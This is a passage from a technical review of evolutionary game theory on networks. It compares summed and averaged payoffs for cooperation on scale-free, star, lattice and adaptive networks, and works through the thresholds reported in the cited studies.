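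Meng and colleagues explain this with two joined stars. Cooperators have to take one hub, win over its leaves, take the other hub and then spread to the rest. If all players update at the same rate, the first hub often copies a defector before its leaves have come over. If a player with k links updates at a rate of 1/k, the hub usually keeps its strategy long enough to win them over. On a link between a hub with 20 links and a neighbour with two, this rule gives the hub's strategy 100 times as many chances to spread as the neighbour's, the same ratio as when the copier chooses and influence is proportional to degree. Hubs therefore have the same advantage on each link whether others copy them readily or they seldom copy others, although the pace of change differs.

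Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, found a more complicated pattern when players weigh their own payoff against those of their neighbours, again with averaged payoffs and weak selection. On regular networks, giving more weight to one's own payoff makes cooperation harder. On scale-free networks, raising the weight only for hubs first made cooperation harder and then easier, and a high enough weight could make it easier than no weight at all. This is probably because a hub that gives some weight to its own payoff competes directly with the neighbours it helps, while a hub that gives it a lot of weight rarely changes strategy.

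Wang looked for this pattern among 464,853 developers on the software-sharing platform GitHub, counting work on other people's projects as cooperation. For the 5% of developers with the most collaborators, Wang measured self-reliance by combining consistent behaviour across projects with a tendency to reject outsiders' contributions. As their self-reliance increased, cooperation among their collaborators first fell and then rose, as in the model. This relationship held after Wang controlled for degree and recent activity. But the data do not include payoffs, so we cannot tell whether developers compare totals or averages, or whether they copy successful colleagues. The link could also run the other way, if well-run projects attract cooperative people and give their maintainers reason to be selective.

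## 2009-2018: How the result changes with the shape of the network

Most simulations that compared summed and averaged payoffs used Barabási-Albert networks with an average degree of 4 or 8. Other networks differ in how many links players have, how unequally the links are spread, how often a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, and whether players can drop a partner. Some studies from these years tested both kinds of payoff on such networks. Others used only one, and their findings about network shape may not hold for the other.

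### More neighbours per player

Genki Ichinose and Hiroki Sayama varied the average degree from 4 to 16 in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*. They put 5,000 players on shuffled Barabási-Albert networks and used the weak prisoner's dilemma, with b from 1.1 to 2, and proportional imitation. Unlike most earlier simulations, theirs began with defectors only, and cooperators appeared through mutation, which switched each player's strategy about once in 200 generations.

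Ichinose and Sayama again found much more cooperation with summed payoffs than with averaged ones, but the gap narrowed as the average degree rose, because cooperation fell under summed payoffs and rose under averaged ones. Santos and Pacheco had found the opposite trend for summed payoffs in 2005. Part of the disagreement comes from the starting conditions, because average degree made less difference when Ichinose and Sayama also tried starting with half the players cooperating.

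They explain the fall by saying that a new cooperator with few links faces fewer defectors, and the rise by saying that a new cooperator with many links is more likely to have another cooperator next to it. Neither argument depends on how players count their payoffs, so these arguments cannot explain why the trends differ. They also remark that extra links help cooperators while cooperators are rare, but mostly give defectors more players to exploit once cooperators are common. This would probably produce both trends, since cooperators were common under summed payoffs and rare under averaged ones.

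A rough calculation shows how much the extra links help at the start. Suppose everyone has k links and averages payoffs. A defector next to a lone cooperator earns b/k, so the cooperator copies it with probability 1/k and lasts about k generations. In that time, mutation turns about 0.005k² of the cooperator's neighbours into cooperators, which is 0.08 neighbours at k = 4 and about 1.3 at k = 16. The lone cooperator therefore usually disappears before any neighbour becomes a cooperator at k = 4, but not at k = 16.

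*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) found that cooperation in the donation game fell as the average degree k rose, on both regular and scale-free networks. Cooperation survived roughly where b/c exceeded k − 1. Players compared payoffs from single games with a random neighbour, the method that Zhang and colleagues had tested against averaging. Half of the 10,000 players cooperated at the start, and there was no mutation. The rise in cooperation that Ichinose and Sayama found may therefore depend on cooperators starting out rare.

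### Cooperation that spreads from small players

Ichinose and Sayama also recorded who copied whom during the first 500 generations, at b = 1.2 and an average degree of 8. Under summed payoffs, players with a wide range of degrees passed cooperation on, and hubs did not change strategy. Under averaged payoffs, cooperation spread mostly from low-degree players to higher-degree ones.

Suppose a cooperator with four links, the smallest number in these networks, has one cooperating neighbour and so averages 0.25 per link. It is linked to a defecting hub with 100 links and ten cooperating neighbours. The hub averages 0.12, so it may copy the small cooperator. Once the hub cooperates, it averages 0.10. A small defector with four links, whose only cooperating neighbour is the hub, averages 0.30. It therefore never copies the hub, while the hub copies it in one comparison out of six. Cooperation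 can thus spread from a small node to the hub but can hardly spread from there. With summed payoffs, the cooperating hub earns 10 and the small defector 1.2, so the defector can copy the hub.

These findings depend heavily on the weak prisoner's dilemma. When Ichinose and Sayama switched to a donation game with c = b − 1, cooperation dropped sharply under both ways of counting payoffs. The earlier pattern appeared only near b = 1.1, where the benefit of cooperating is 11 times its cost, and was gone by b = 1.2, where the benefit is still six times the cost.

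### Mutation

Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, measured how many cooperators a population needs before cooperation spreads by itself. For each number of cooperators, they estimated the chance of gaining one minus the chance of losing one, averaged over 30,000 runs. Each population had about 1,000 players, with an average degree of 4, who played a donation game under the Fermi rule.

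When players on Barabási-Albert networks without mutation summed their payoffs, cooperation tended to spread once 40.2% of them cooperated. Averaging payoffs raised this threshold to 91.7%. On regular networks, cooperators and defectors settled into a stable mixture, and averaging raised the share of cooperators by only about two percentage points. On these networks, averaging only weakens selection, which would explain why the change was small.

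The thresholds on Barabási-Albert networks are rough because they don't account for which players cooperate. With summed payoffs, 93 of 500 runs ended in full cooperation when 20% of players started as cooperators, well below the threshold, presumably because cooperators happened to occupy enough of the hubs.

When 1% of updates ended in a mutation, summing and averaging payoffs gave similar results on Barabási-Albert networks, with about 47.5% cooperators under summed payoffs and 39% under averaged ones. Mutation alone would lead to 50% cooperators whatever they earned, and payoffs had little influence in these runs because β was only 0.1, so the similarity does not mean that mutation protects cooperation from averaging. Mutation had already greatly reduced cooperation under summed payoffs, which left less for averaging to remove. Without mutation, a population that started with 80% cooperators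 reached 97% under summed payoffs.

Ichinose and colleagues conclude that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable to mutation, because cooperation rarely recovers after a mutation destroys a cooperating hub. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with regular networks is weak because the settings differed. On the regular networks, the benefit of cooperating was 201 times its cost, compared with five times on the scale-free networks, and β was 100 times higher.

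### Unequal numbers of links

Fu and colleagues showed that concentrating links on a few hubs helped cooperation when payoffs were summed but hardly mattered when they were averaged. Maciejewski and colleagues calculated that averaging payoffs on a star network removes the support for cooperation altogether.

A formula for summed payoffs shows why inequality loses most of its value. Devlin and Treloar (2009), in *A network criterion for the success of cooperation*, compared the average degree V of all players with the average degree N of their neighbours. N is larger than V on an unequal network. They predicted that most players cooperate when

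c/b < (N − V)/N.

With V = 6 and N = 13.35, which they measured on one of their networks, the limit is 0.55. They tested the formula on networks of 10,000 players between the Erdős-Rényi and Barabási-Albert types. It matched the simulations closely at average degrees of 6 and 8, and less closely at 4.

To derive it, they imagined a cooperator with N links next to a defector with V links, each with the same number d of defecting neighbours. The cooperator earns (N − d)b − Nc in total and the defector earns (V − d)b. The two totals are equal at the limit above, whatever d is. If both players average their payoffs instead, they do equally well when

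c/b = d(1/V − 1/N).

With d = 1, the limit drops from 0.55 to 0.09, and it stays above zero only because one defector is a smaller share of the cooperator's larger neighbourhood. Devlin and Treloar simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma, whose payoffs differ from those in the derivation, so their formula summarises the simulations better than it explains them. Exact thresholds for arbitrary networks came later.

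With single random games, unequal numbers of neighbours slightly reduced cooperation. Iyer and Killingback averaged the final share of cooperators over the full range of cost-to-benefit ratios, and in all three games they studied the average was highest on random regular networks and lowest on scale-free ones. They suggest this is because many players are next to a hub, and a hub's neighbours are close to a random sample of the population, which gives a cooperating hub little protection from defectors.

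Payoff differences that do not come from degree can help cooperation even when players average their payoffs over their neighbours. *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations* (Amaral, Wardil and colleagues, 2016) studied a model in which each pair of neighbours played one of two games at random. The games had the same T but a different S, so that one was often a snowdrift game and the other a prisoner's dilemma. The paper compared summed and averaged payoffs on scale-free networks, random networks and lattices. When the two values of S were close together, the outcome was the same as in a single game with their average. When they were further apart, cooperation rose with both summed and averaged payoffs. On scale-free networks with averaged payoffs and players updating one at a time, the gain reached 15 percentage points at T = 1.45. Dividing by degree cannot remove this effect,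 because the random choice of game creates differences between players with equal numbers of links.

### Clustering and links between hubs

In most social networks, two friends of the same person are often friends with each other. The clustering coefficient measures this as the share of pairs of a player's neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over all players. People with many contacts also tend to know one another. Barabási-Albert networks have almost no clustering, and their hubs are not especially likely to be linked to each other.

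In *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness*, Antonioni and Tomassini tested both ways of counting payoffs on more lifelike networks. They grew networks of 4,000 players with an average degree of 8 by linking each newcomer to one or two random players and then to some of those players' neighbours. The resulting networks have closely linked groups, a clustering coefficient of 0.36 (against 0.01 for Barabási-Albert networks) and hubs that tend to link to each other. Their largest hubs are smaller than those in a Barabási-Albert network of the same size.

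Under proportional imitation and summed payoffs, 13.5% of players cooperated on the social networks and 14.1% on the Barabási-Albert networks, averaged over all the prisoner's dilemmas they tried. They suggest that closely linked groups supported cooperation on the social networks by resisting defectors, whereas hubs spread it on the Barabási-Albert networks.

Under proportional imitation, groups did not protect cooperation from averaging, although we might expect them to if they replaced hubs in this way. With averaged payoffs, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma nearly disappeared on both networks, and in the snowdrift game it fell to about the level of a well-mixed population. When players copied their best neighbour instead, both networks gave results close to those of a random regular network, with a small advantage for the social ones. This advantage is the only sign in these tests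 that social structure helps when payoffs are averaged. It may come from the clustering, the groups or the smaller hubs, since the social networks differ from Barabási-Albert networks in all three ways.

Other studies changed only clustering, but each used just one way of counting payoffs. *Enhancement of cooperation in highly clustered scale-free networks* (2008) raised the clustering coefficient from 0 to 0.65 without changing players' degrees, and found more cooperation. Iyer and Killingback varied it from 0 to 0.5 on scale-free networks, with payoffs from single games, and found no effect. They suggest that closely linked groups have fewer links to one another, which stops cooperation from spreading between them. Their game and copying rule also differed, so the way of counting may not explain the disagreement.

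Links between hubs may also have different effects depending on how payoffs are counted. Nath and colleagues found that too many of these links harm cooperation when payoffs are summed. With single random games, cooperation was higher on networks where hubs link to hubs. Iyer and Killingback attribute this to the players with few links, who are then mostly neighbours of one another and can form cooperating clusters. Hubs that are linked to each other also separate fewer of these players. This fits Liang and colleagues' observation that hubs broke up the cooperators on a scale-free network into small fragments when players averaged their payoffs. But no study here varied the links between hubs under both ways of counting, so the difference remains a guess.

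### When players can change partners

On a fixed network, a cooperator cannot get rid of a defecting neighbour. Yoshino and Masuda (2010), in *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma*, let links appear and disappear during play and found that cooperation survives even when players average their payoffs.

Yoshino and Masuda used 100 players and a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Every pair of players got repeated chances to change its link. An unlinked pair formed a link with probability 0.0225, regardless of the players' strategies. A linked pair broke up with probability 0.1 if both cooperated, 0.32 if both defected and 0.8 if only one cooperated. Yoshino and Masuda varied how quickly links changed relative to how quickly players reconsidered their strategies. With both total and averaged payoffs, cooperators did well if links changed quickly enough and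 enough players cooperated at the start. Cooperation was only slightly harder to maintain with averaged payoffs.

The breakup rates explain why. If links settle before anyone changes strategy, two cooperators are linked about 18% of the time, two defectors 7% and a mixed pair 3%. With 50 cooperators and 50 defectors, this gives the following averages.

| | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 10.6 | 4.7 |
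| Share of neighbours that cooperate | 87% | 29% |
| Summed payoff | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Averaged payoff | 0.37 | 0.29 |

On a fixed network with strategies placed at random, half of everyone's neighbours would cooperate, and the averaged payoffs would be 0 for a cooperator and 0.5 for a defector. When players can change partners, cooperators get more links, which matters only if payoffs are summed, and more cooperative neighbours, which matters whether payoffs are summed or averaged.

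Cooperation was still slightly harder to maintain with averaged payoffs, probably because averaging favours a lone defector when nearly everyone else cooperates. The defector has only about three links, all to cooperators, and earns about 2.7 in total, compared with 9 for a cooperator. Per game, however, the defector earns 1 and the cooperator earns 0.5.

Yoshino and Masuda then made some players much more likely to gain links. Degrees became far more unequal, but cooperation still emerged under both ways of counting payoffs. Starting from a sparse random network instead of a complete one made little difference. Death-birth updating allowed cooperation, but birth-death updating made it hard to achieve, as it does on fixed networks.

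They also swapped two of the breakup rates, so that links between defectors lasted longer than links between cooperators. Cooperation became harder but was still possible. By the same calculation, when half the players cooperate, cooperators now earn less in total than defectors (about 1.0 against 1.4) but more per game (0.21 against 0.13). Averaging can therefore help cooperators when defectors have more links.

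Yoshino and Masuda point out that Fu, Wu and Wang had already found cooperation under both ways of counting payoffs, using a different rule for changing links. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (2017) describes a partner-switching rule of this kind, in which a cooperator drops a defecting partner and links to another player at random. Play stops when no links between cooperators and defectors remain.

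Faster rewiring can also work against cooperators. In *Effects of updating rules on the coevolving prisoner's dilemma* (2017), faster partner switching helped cooperation when a player picked a neighbour to copy, but suppressed it when a player picked a neighbour to pass its strategy to. Cooperators gain links as defectors lose them, so others pick them more often, which helps them only if the picked player is the one copied. In Yoshino and Masuda's main model, one of the two players comparing payoffs always takes the other's strategy, and the odds of who copies whom don't depend on which of them did the picking. Their result therefore does not depend on cooperators being copied more often because of their extra links.

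Antonioni and Tomassini (2011), in *Network Fluctuations Hinder Cooperation in Evolutionary Games*, found that random changes to links reduced cooperation when payoffs were summed. They used Barabási-Albert networks of 2,000 players and repeatedly replaced the whole network while players kept their strategies. Across their prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation was 13.1% on a fixed network, 2.5% with a new network every ten rounds and 0.9% with a new one every round. Swapping or rewiring single links at random also reduced it. With summed payoffs, random changes separate a cooperating hub from the neighbours it has converted to cooperation. By contrast, when links change according to players' strategies, cooperators become surrounded by other cooperators.

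### Whether hubs should keep their advantage

Xie, Shi and Lin (2017), in *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation*, object that averaging takes too much away from well-connected players. Like others who favour summing, they point out that some people are better than others at gaining from contacts. They add that averaging can leave hubs with lower payoffs than players with few links, whereas leaders and well-known people usually earn more. They accept that time and energy are limited, but prefer to sum payoffs and limit the number of games per player in each round.

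In their model, a player can have at most W partners per round, and two neighbours play only if neither has reached that limit. The best-connected players choose first. On Barabási-Albert networks with an average degree of 4, cooperation rose with W. At W = 4, it was much lower than on a ring where everyone has four neighbours. So a tight limit on partners removes the hubs' advantage without dividing payoffs by the number of neighbours.

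Cooperation among hubs also depended on how players chose their partners. When players chose at random from their neighbours, all the hubs cooperated at b = 1.7 and W = 16. When players preferred well-connected neighbours, hubs mostly played one another and many defected. Xie and colleagues consider this preference more realistic, so their remedy preserves less of the hubs' advantage than summing payoffs over all neighbours does.

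The usual reply is that links have a cost, which is the reason Amaral and colleagues give for dividing by degree. Antonioni and Tomassini accept this only in part. They describe full averaging as an extreme case, and in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* they suggest that real situations probably lie between averaged and accumulated payoffs.

They therefore also tested mixtures of the sum and the average on their social networks. As the weight on the average rose, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. Under proportional imitation, cooperation fell most in absolute terms in the snowdrift game, while the little cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma disappeared. When players copied their best neighbour, the social networks kept more cooperation than Barabási-Albert networks at almost every mixture. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma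 and the snowdrift game was still much lower under pure averaging than under pure summing.

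## 2014: The star network worked out by hand

Almost everything known about averaging on Barabási-Albert networks comes from simulations, because such networks are too irregular for simple formulas. A star, with one hub and N leaves, is regular enough to solve exactly. In 2014, Maciejewski and colleagues worked out when selection favours cooperation on a star if players imitate one another. With accumulated payoffs, selection favours cooperation on a large star if the benefit b is more than three times the cost c, but with averaged payoffs it never favours cooperation.

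### Two different games on one star

Each player in the model starts one game per round on average. A leaf can play only with the hub, so the hub plays N + 1 games and each leaf plays 1 + 1/N. Every link therefore carries the same number of games, and this common factor changes only the strength of selection.

As in the earlier case of a hub with 50 neighbours, averaging payoffs raises the ratio of cost to benefit when a leaf helps and lowers it when the hub helps. With N = 10 leaves, b = 4 and c = 1, the ratio is Nc/b = 2.5 for a leaf and c/(Nb) = 0.025 for the hub, compared with 0.25 for both when payoffs accumulate. A leaf's help costs it more than the hub gains whenever b/c is below N. Nearly every player on a star is a leaf and so faces a much harsher dilemma than b and c alone would imply. The same applies, less severely, to the many players with few links on a scale-free network.

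Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that only accumulated payoffs allow a meaningful comparison between networks. With averaged payoffs, players on a lattice and on a scale-free network are playing different games, even if b, c and the average degree are the same. This is a good reason for caution, but it depends on what the score represents. If the score is a player's fitness, averaging changes the effective cost and benefit of cooperating. If players copy whoever earns more per game, the game is the same everywhere and only the comparison between players differs. The mathematics is identical under both readings, so it can't be used to choose between them.

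### Who is ahead when hub and leaf compare

On a star, every comparison is between the hub and a leaf. Let i be the number of leaves that cooperate. When the hub and the leaf use different strategies, their payoffs in the donation game are as follows.

| | Accumulated | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating hub | bi − cN | bi/N − c |
| Defecting leaf | b | b |
| Defecting hub | bi | bi/N |
| Cooperating leaf | −c | −c |

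With averaged payoffs, a defector always earns more than a cooperating neighbour. A cooperating hub averages at most b − c, while a defecting leaf earns b. A defecting hub earns at least zero, while a cooperating leaf earns −c. This holds for any b/c, number of leaves and strength of selection.

With accumulated payoffs, a cooperating hub earns more than a defecting leaf if the number of cooperating leaves, i, is greater than 1 + cN/b. With N = 100 leaves and b = 4c, the hub needs more than 26 cooperating leaves. A defecting hub still earns more than any cooperating leaf, but its payoff falls each time a leaf copies it.

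The threshold of 3 follows from these payoffs. If payoffs hardly affect copying, the leaves tend to share the hub's strategy, since the hub is the only player they can copy. On a large star, an average of two-thirds of the leaves cooperate across all comparisons between a cooperating hub and a defecting leaf, and one-third across all comparisons between a defecting hub and a cooperating leaf. With accumulated payoffs, the hub earns far more than any leaf, so the outcome depends on how much a hub earns with each strategy. A cooperating hub earns N(2b/3 − c) and a defecting hub earns N·b/3, so the cooperating hub earns more if b > 3c.

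With averaged payoffs, the leaf's earnings count as much as the hub's. The cooperating hub earns b/3 + c less than the defecting leaf, and the cooperating leaf earns less than the defecting hub by the same amount.

Cooperators struggle on a star partly because players always compare themselves with someone they have just played. Hauert and Miȩkisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, isolated this effect in a very large population without a network, where each player plays k games. If rivals do not play each other, defectors are ahead by c on average. If one of the k games is against the rival, defectors are ahead by c + b/k, because a cooperator then helps its own rival. Cooperators lose in both cases, but faster in the second. In the snowdrift game with k = 4 and a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.3, playing the rival lowers the stable share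 of cooperators from 70% to 50%.

A leaf plays only one game, against its rival the hub, so this effect applies to it in full. The hub plays N games, including that one. If payoffs are summed, the hub's other games can outweigh it, but averaging brings the hub's earnings back to the scale of a single game.

### Counting mutants

Theorists usually judge which strategy selection favours by comparing two fixation probabilities: ρ_C, the chance that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors, and ρ_D, the chance that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. If mutations are rare, one strategy dies out long before the next mutant appears, so the population nearly always consists of one type. If both kinds of mutant also appear equally often and ρ_C > ρ_D, the population spends more time all cooperators than all defectors.

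Maciejewski and colleagues note that cooperator and defector mutants need not appear equally often on a heterogeneous network. In their model a mutation is an error in copying, so mutants appear most often where players copy most often. When everyone defects, all payoffs are zero, and a player that compares itself with a neighbour copies it half the time. When everyone cooperates and payoffs accumulate, the hub earns N times as much as a leaf. Leaves then copy the hub more than half the time, and the hub copies them less than half the time. Because there are many leaves and only one hub, there is more copying in total, and so more errors, than when everyone defects.

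Suppose there are ten leaves, mutual cooperation is worth 1, and the strength of selection δ is 0.1. Defectors then appear among cooperators about 37% more often than cooperators appear among defectors. On a large star, where leaves almost always copy the hub, they appear twice as often. The correct test is therefore

μ_C ρ_C > μ_D ρ_D,

where μ_C and μ_D are the rates at which cooperators and defectors arise in a population of the other type.

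Where a mutant appears also matters. If payoffs have no effect, a mutant on the hub takes over the star with probability 1/2, and a mutant on a given leaf with probability 1/(2N), because a leaf always looks at the hub while the hub looks at that leaf only one time in N. In the example with ten leaves, a new defector appears on the hub 3.6% of the time, compared with 9.1% if all players were equally likely to mutate. With 100 leaves and the same δ, the chance that it appears on the hub is below one in a million.

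These two corrections cancel under weak selection. More copying by the leaves produces more defectors there, while less copying by the hub produces fewer on the hub. There are N leaves, but a mutant on a leaf is 1/N as likely to take over as a mutant on the hub, so the two effects offset each other. The usual test, which places one mutant at random and does not correct for rates, therefore gives the right threshold. Making only one correction gives a wrong threshold. For example, if mutants start where copying errors put them but the calculation ignores the difference in rates, the formulas in the 2014 paper give a threshold of 2 on a large star instead of 3.

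The general warning is sound, but on the star it matters mainly to modellers who place mutants realistically or study stronger selection. The same problem arises under other update rules. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* notes that under birth-death updating, a star strengthens the effect of selection if mutants start at random positions, but not if they start at the hub, where offspring usually land.

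Maciejewski and colleagues also revise the test for whether a mutation is beneficial. The usual test is whether a mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/(N + 1), the chance for a neutral mutant on a star with N + 1 players. In an all-cooperator star with accumulated payoffs, a newcomer that arises by copying usually starts on a leaf, so even one with the same strategy as everyone else has less than this chance of fixing. With ten leaves and δ = 0.01, its chance is 8.8% instead of 9.1%. In the donation game under weak selection, the revised test and the comparison of ρ_C with ρ_D always agree.

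### The thresholds

For games scaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the exact conditions for selection to favour cooperation under weak selection are

T − S < (N − 1)/(2N) with averaged payoffs, and

T − S < 2N(N − 1)/(N² + 4N − 1) with accumulated payoffs.

In the 2014 paper, the second formula has N + 1 instead of N − 1 in the numerator. This must be a misprint, because the paper's own fixation probabilities lead to N − 1. The limit for a very large star is 2 either way, but the error matters on small stars.

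Scaling the donation game in the same way gives T = b/(b − c) and S = −c/(b − c), so that T − S = (b + c)/(b − c). This is always greater than 1, and the limit for averaged payoffs is always less than 1/2, so averaging rules out cooperation. With accumulated payoffs, the condition becomes

b/c > (3N² + 2N − 1)/(N² − 6N + 1),

provided that N is at least 6.

| Leaves | Limit on T − S, averaged | Limit on T − S, accumulated | Donation game, accumulated: b/c must exceed |
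|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.91 | no value is enough |
| 6 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 119 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.29 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 1.59 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 3.2 |
| very many | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |

The misprinted formula would give thresholds of 4.4 at ten leaves and 3.1 at 100. In *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies*, McAvoy, Allen and Nowak (2019) used a method that works for any network to derive the threshold for accumulated payoffs. Their formula matches the corrected one at every size. They also found that averaged payoffs never favour cooperation on the star.

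Cooperation does badly on small stars because a hub with few leaves has few other games to offset the one against its rival. With five leaves or fewer, even summing payoffs cannot make up for this.

A large star supports cooperation only because its players have unequal degrees. McAvoy and colleagues prove that when players compare themselves with one random neighbour, weak selection never favours cooperation on a homogeneous network, one that looks the same from every player's position. Extra hubs raise the threshold for cooperation. If m hubs are linked to one another and to every leaf, it approaches 4m − 1 as leaves are added, which is 3 for one hub, 7 for two and 23 for six. This fits Nath and colleagues' finding that too many links between hubs reduce cooperation.

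Averaging payoffs on a star can make cooperation harder than in a well-mixed population, not just cancel the hub's advantage. *Evolutionary Games on Star Graphs Under Various Updating Rules* (Hadjichrysanthou, Broom and Rychtář, 2011) had already given the fixation probabilities for averaged payoffs under four rules, including death-birth updating. On a large star under weak selection, all four favour cooperation if T − S < 1, the same condition as in a large well-mixed population. The donation game never meets this condition. Under imitation, T − S must be below 1/2, so a game with T − S = 0.75 favours cooperation in a well-mixed population but not on a star with averaged payoffs.

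In the weak prisoner's dilemma, T − S is b, so on a large star with accumulated payoffs selection favours cooperation at any temptation below 2. Santos and Pacheco found high cooperation in the same range in 2005, but the agreement is partly coincidence, because their copying rule was far from weak selection and their networks had many hubs.

The formulas also cover a negative b, where players bear a cost to harm their neighbours. On a large star with averaged payoffs, selection favours such spite if the harm is more than three times the cost (b/c < −3). Maciejewski and colleagues mention this condition only to show that no positive benefit satisfies it.

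The thresholds hold only if δ is small compared with 1/N, because a hub's accumulated payoff grows with the number of leaves. With stronger selection and b = 4c, either strategy is hard to replace on a star of 100 leaves, so the outcome depends mostly on which one the population starts with. A lone cooperator on the hub earns −100c and soon copies a defecting leaf. A lone defector on a leaf earns 4c next to a hub earning 296c, and soon copies the hub.

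### Lattices and scale-free networks

Maciejewski and colleagues also ran simulations with 2,500 players and an average degree of 4, on square lattices and on Barabási-Albert networks. A random half of the players started as cooperators, and players updated one at a time under the Fermi rule, without mutations. Each run lasted 16 million updates, or 6,400 per player, and the last 2.5 million counted towards the result. They averaged the results of 500 runs and generated a new scale-free network every 50 runs.

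With accumulated payoffs, scale-free networks had more cooperation than lattices in the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. With averaged payoffs this advantage was much smaller, and in games with T − S below 1 scale-free networks had less cooperation than lattices. No prisoner's dilemma has T − S below 1, so this happened only in milder games. A large star with averaged payoffs is also worse for cooperation than a well-mixed population when T − S is between 1/2 and 1, which suggests that the star reproduces some of the behaviour of the larger networks. The comparison is loose because a lattice is not a well-mixed population and the simulations did not use weak selection.

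### One clock for games and strategy changes

Maciejewski and colleagues prefer accumulated payoffs but see a difficulty with them too. Nearly all simulations let each player play every neighbour before anyone changes strategy, and a hub with hundreds of neighbours may not have time for that.

They therefore combine games and strategy changes in a single sequence of steps. Each step starts with a random player. With probability ω, it plays one game with a random neighbour, and each adds its payoff to its running total. Otherwise, it compares its total with that of a random neighbour and may copy the neighbour's strategy under the Fermi rule. Copying resets the player's total to zero, even if the neighbour was using the same strategy.

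On average, a player starts ω/(1 − ω) games in the interval between one time it reconsiders its strategy and the next. This is 1/9 of a game at ω = 0.1, 1/3 at ω = 0.25, one game at ω = 0.5 and nine at ω = 0.9. Its neighbours also start games with it, so a player with more neighbours plays more games. At ω = 0.25, a typical player with four links plays about two-thirds of a game per interval, and a hub with 100 links plays nearly nine.

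In the donation game, the average share of cooperators stays at its starting value of 50% at both extremes of ω. At ω = 0 nobody plays and strategies spread at random, while close to ω = 1 players hardly ever reconsider their strategies. Between the extremes, cooperation was highest at about ω = 0.5 on lattices, with as many games as strategy updates, and at about ω = 0.25 on scale-free networks, with three updates for every game. This is probably because hubs still play enough games at the lower rate to build up a lead, while no player on a lattice does.

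When games greatly outnumbered updates, scale-free networks lost almost all of their advantage over lattices in supporting cooperation. Maciejewski and colleagues call the two virtually indistinguishable, although their maps for a wider range of games still show slightly more cooperation on scale-free networks.

Lattices catch up because inequality develops on them by chance. A player that happens to play a few more profitable games gets a higher total, so it is less likely to copy anyone. It then keeps adding to that total, which makes it even less likely to copy. At ω = 0.98, some players on the lattice almost never changed strategy, and the number of games played since the last copying varied nearly as much as on a scale-free network. These players are the hubs on a scale-free network but a random selection on a lattice. Either way, their starting strategies have a lasting influence on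 the result, much as in Masuda's simulations at high participation costs, where players with few links kept their first strategy almost indefinitely.

### Playing every neighbour between updates

The usual assumption looks like the case in which games are very fast compared with strategy changes. But in that case, scale-free networks lose their lead in the shared-clock model, whereas they have a large lead in the usual simulations with accumulated payoffs. This is probably because the usual simulations recalculate each total from the neighbours' current strategies, while the shared-clock model keeps running totals. In the usual simulations, a defecting hub becomes poor as soon as its neighbours have copied it. With running totals, it keeps everything it earned while they still cooperated. A defector in the donation game never gets a negative payoff, so its total cannot fall until it copies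 someone. Cooperating hubs are therefore much less able to overtake defecting ones.

The lead may therefore vanish more because of how long players remember their earnings than because of the number of games. Testing this would require a version in which earnings count for less over time, which Maciejewski and colleagues did not run.

Limited time partly supports averaging. When games were rare, at ω = 0.1, differences in earnings had little time to grow, and the maps of cooperation looked more like those for averaged payoffs than those for accumulated ones. At higher rates they did not. A modeller who wants to represent busy hubs can therefore limit the number of games directly, as Xie and colleagues later did with a cap on partners, without dividing payoffs by degree. How much of the hubs' advantage remains depends on the limit chosen. A time limit shared by the whole population slows everyone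 equally and still leaves hubs with more games than others, while a tight cap on each player removes most of those extra games.

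## 2017-2026: Exact thresholds, and who bears the costs

Theorists had only a rule of thumb from 2006 for networks less symmetrical than the star, and it works best on regular networks. An exact formula for networks with unequal degrees came a decade later. According to that formula, how much averaging payoffs harms cooperation depends on which players compete with each other. Later studies varied who bears the cost of cooperation and who receives the benefit, and found that some ways of dividing by the number of neighbours help cooperators.

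### The rule b/c > k

On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, death-birth updating with weak selection favours cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is greater than k. Here, "favours" means that a lone cooperator's fixation probability exceeds 1/N in a population of N players. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) derived this rule for accumulated payoffs in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, but averaging payoffs gives the same rule on a regular network.

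The rule follows from comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete for the same empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because neighbours copy one another, cooperators tend to be next to cooperators, and under weak selection a cooperator has on average one more cooperator among those k − 1 neighbours than a defector. It therefore receives b more than the defector but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b > ck.

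Ohtsuki and colleagues obtained the figure of one extra cooperator by pair approximation, which tracks pairs of neighbours and ignores larger patterns. *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011) later gave a rigorous proof. If the updating player can also keep its own strategy, in competition with those of its neighbours, the threshold rises to k + 2, because defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators there and so are less likely to change.

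Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated random and scale-free networks with 100 or 500 players, using the average degree as k. The rule b/c > k was roughly right, though it fitted scale-free networks slightly less well, and the condition was necessary but not sufficient. The rule fails on a large star, where the average degree is close to 2 but no value of b/c is high enough to favour cooperation under death-birth updating.

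### Meeting times of random walkers

*Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2017) gives the exact condition for selection to favour cooperation on any network. Its main result assumes averaged payoffs, death-birth updating and weak selection. No fast general method can exist for arbitrary selection strength unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

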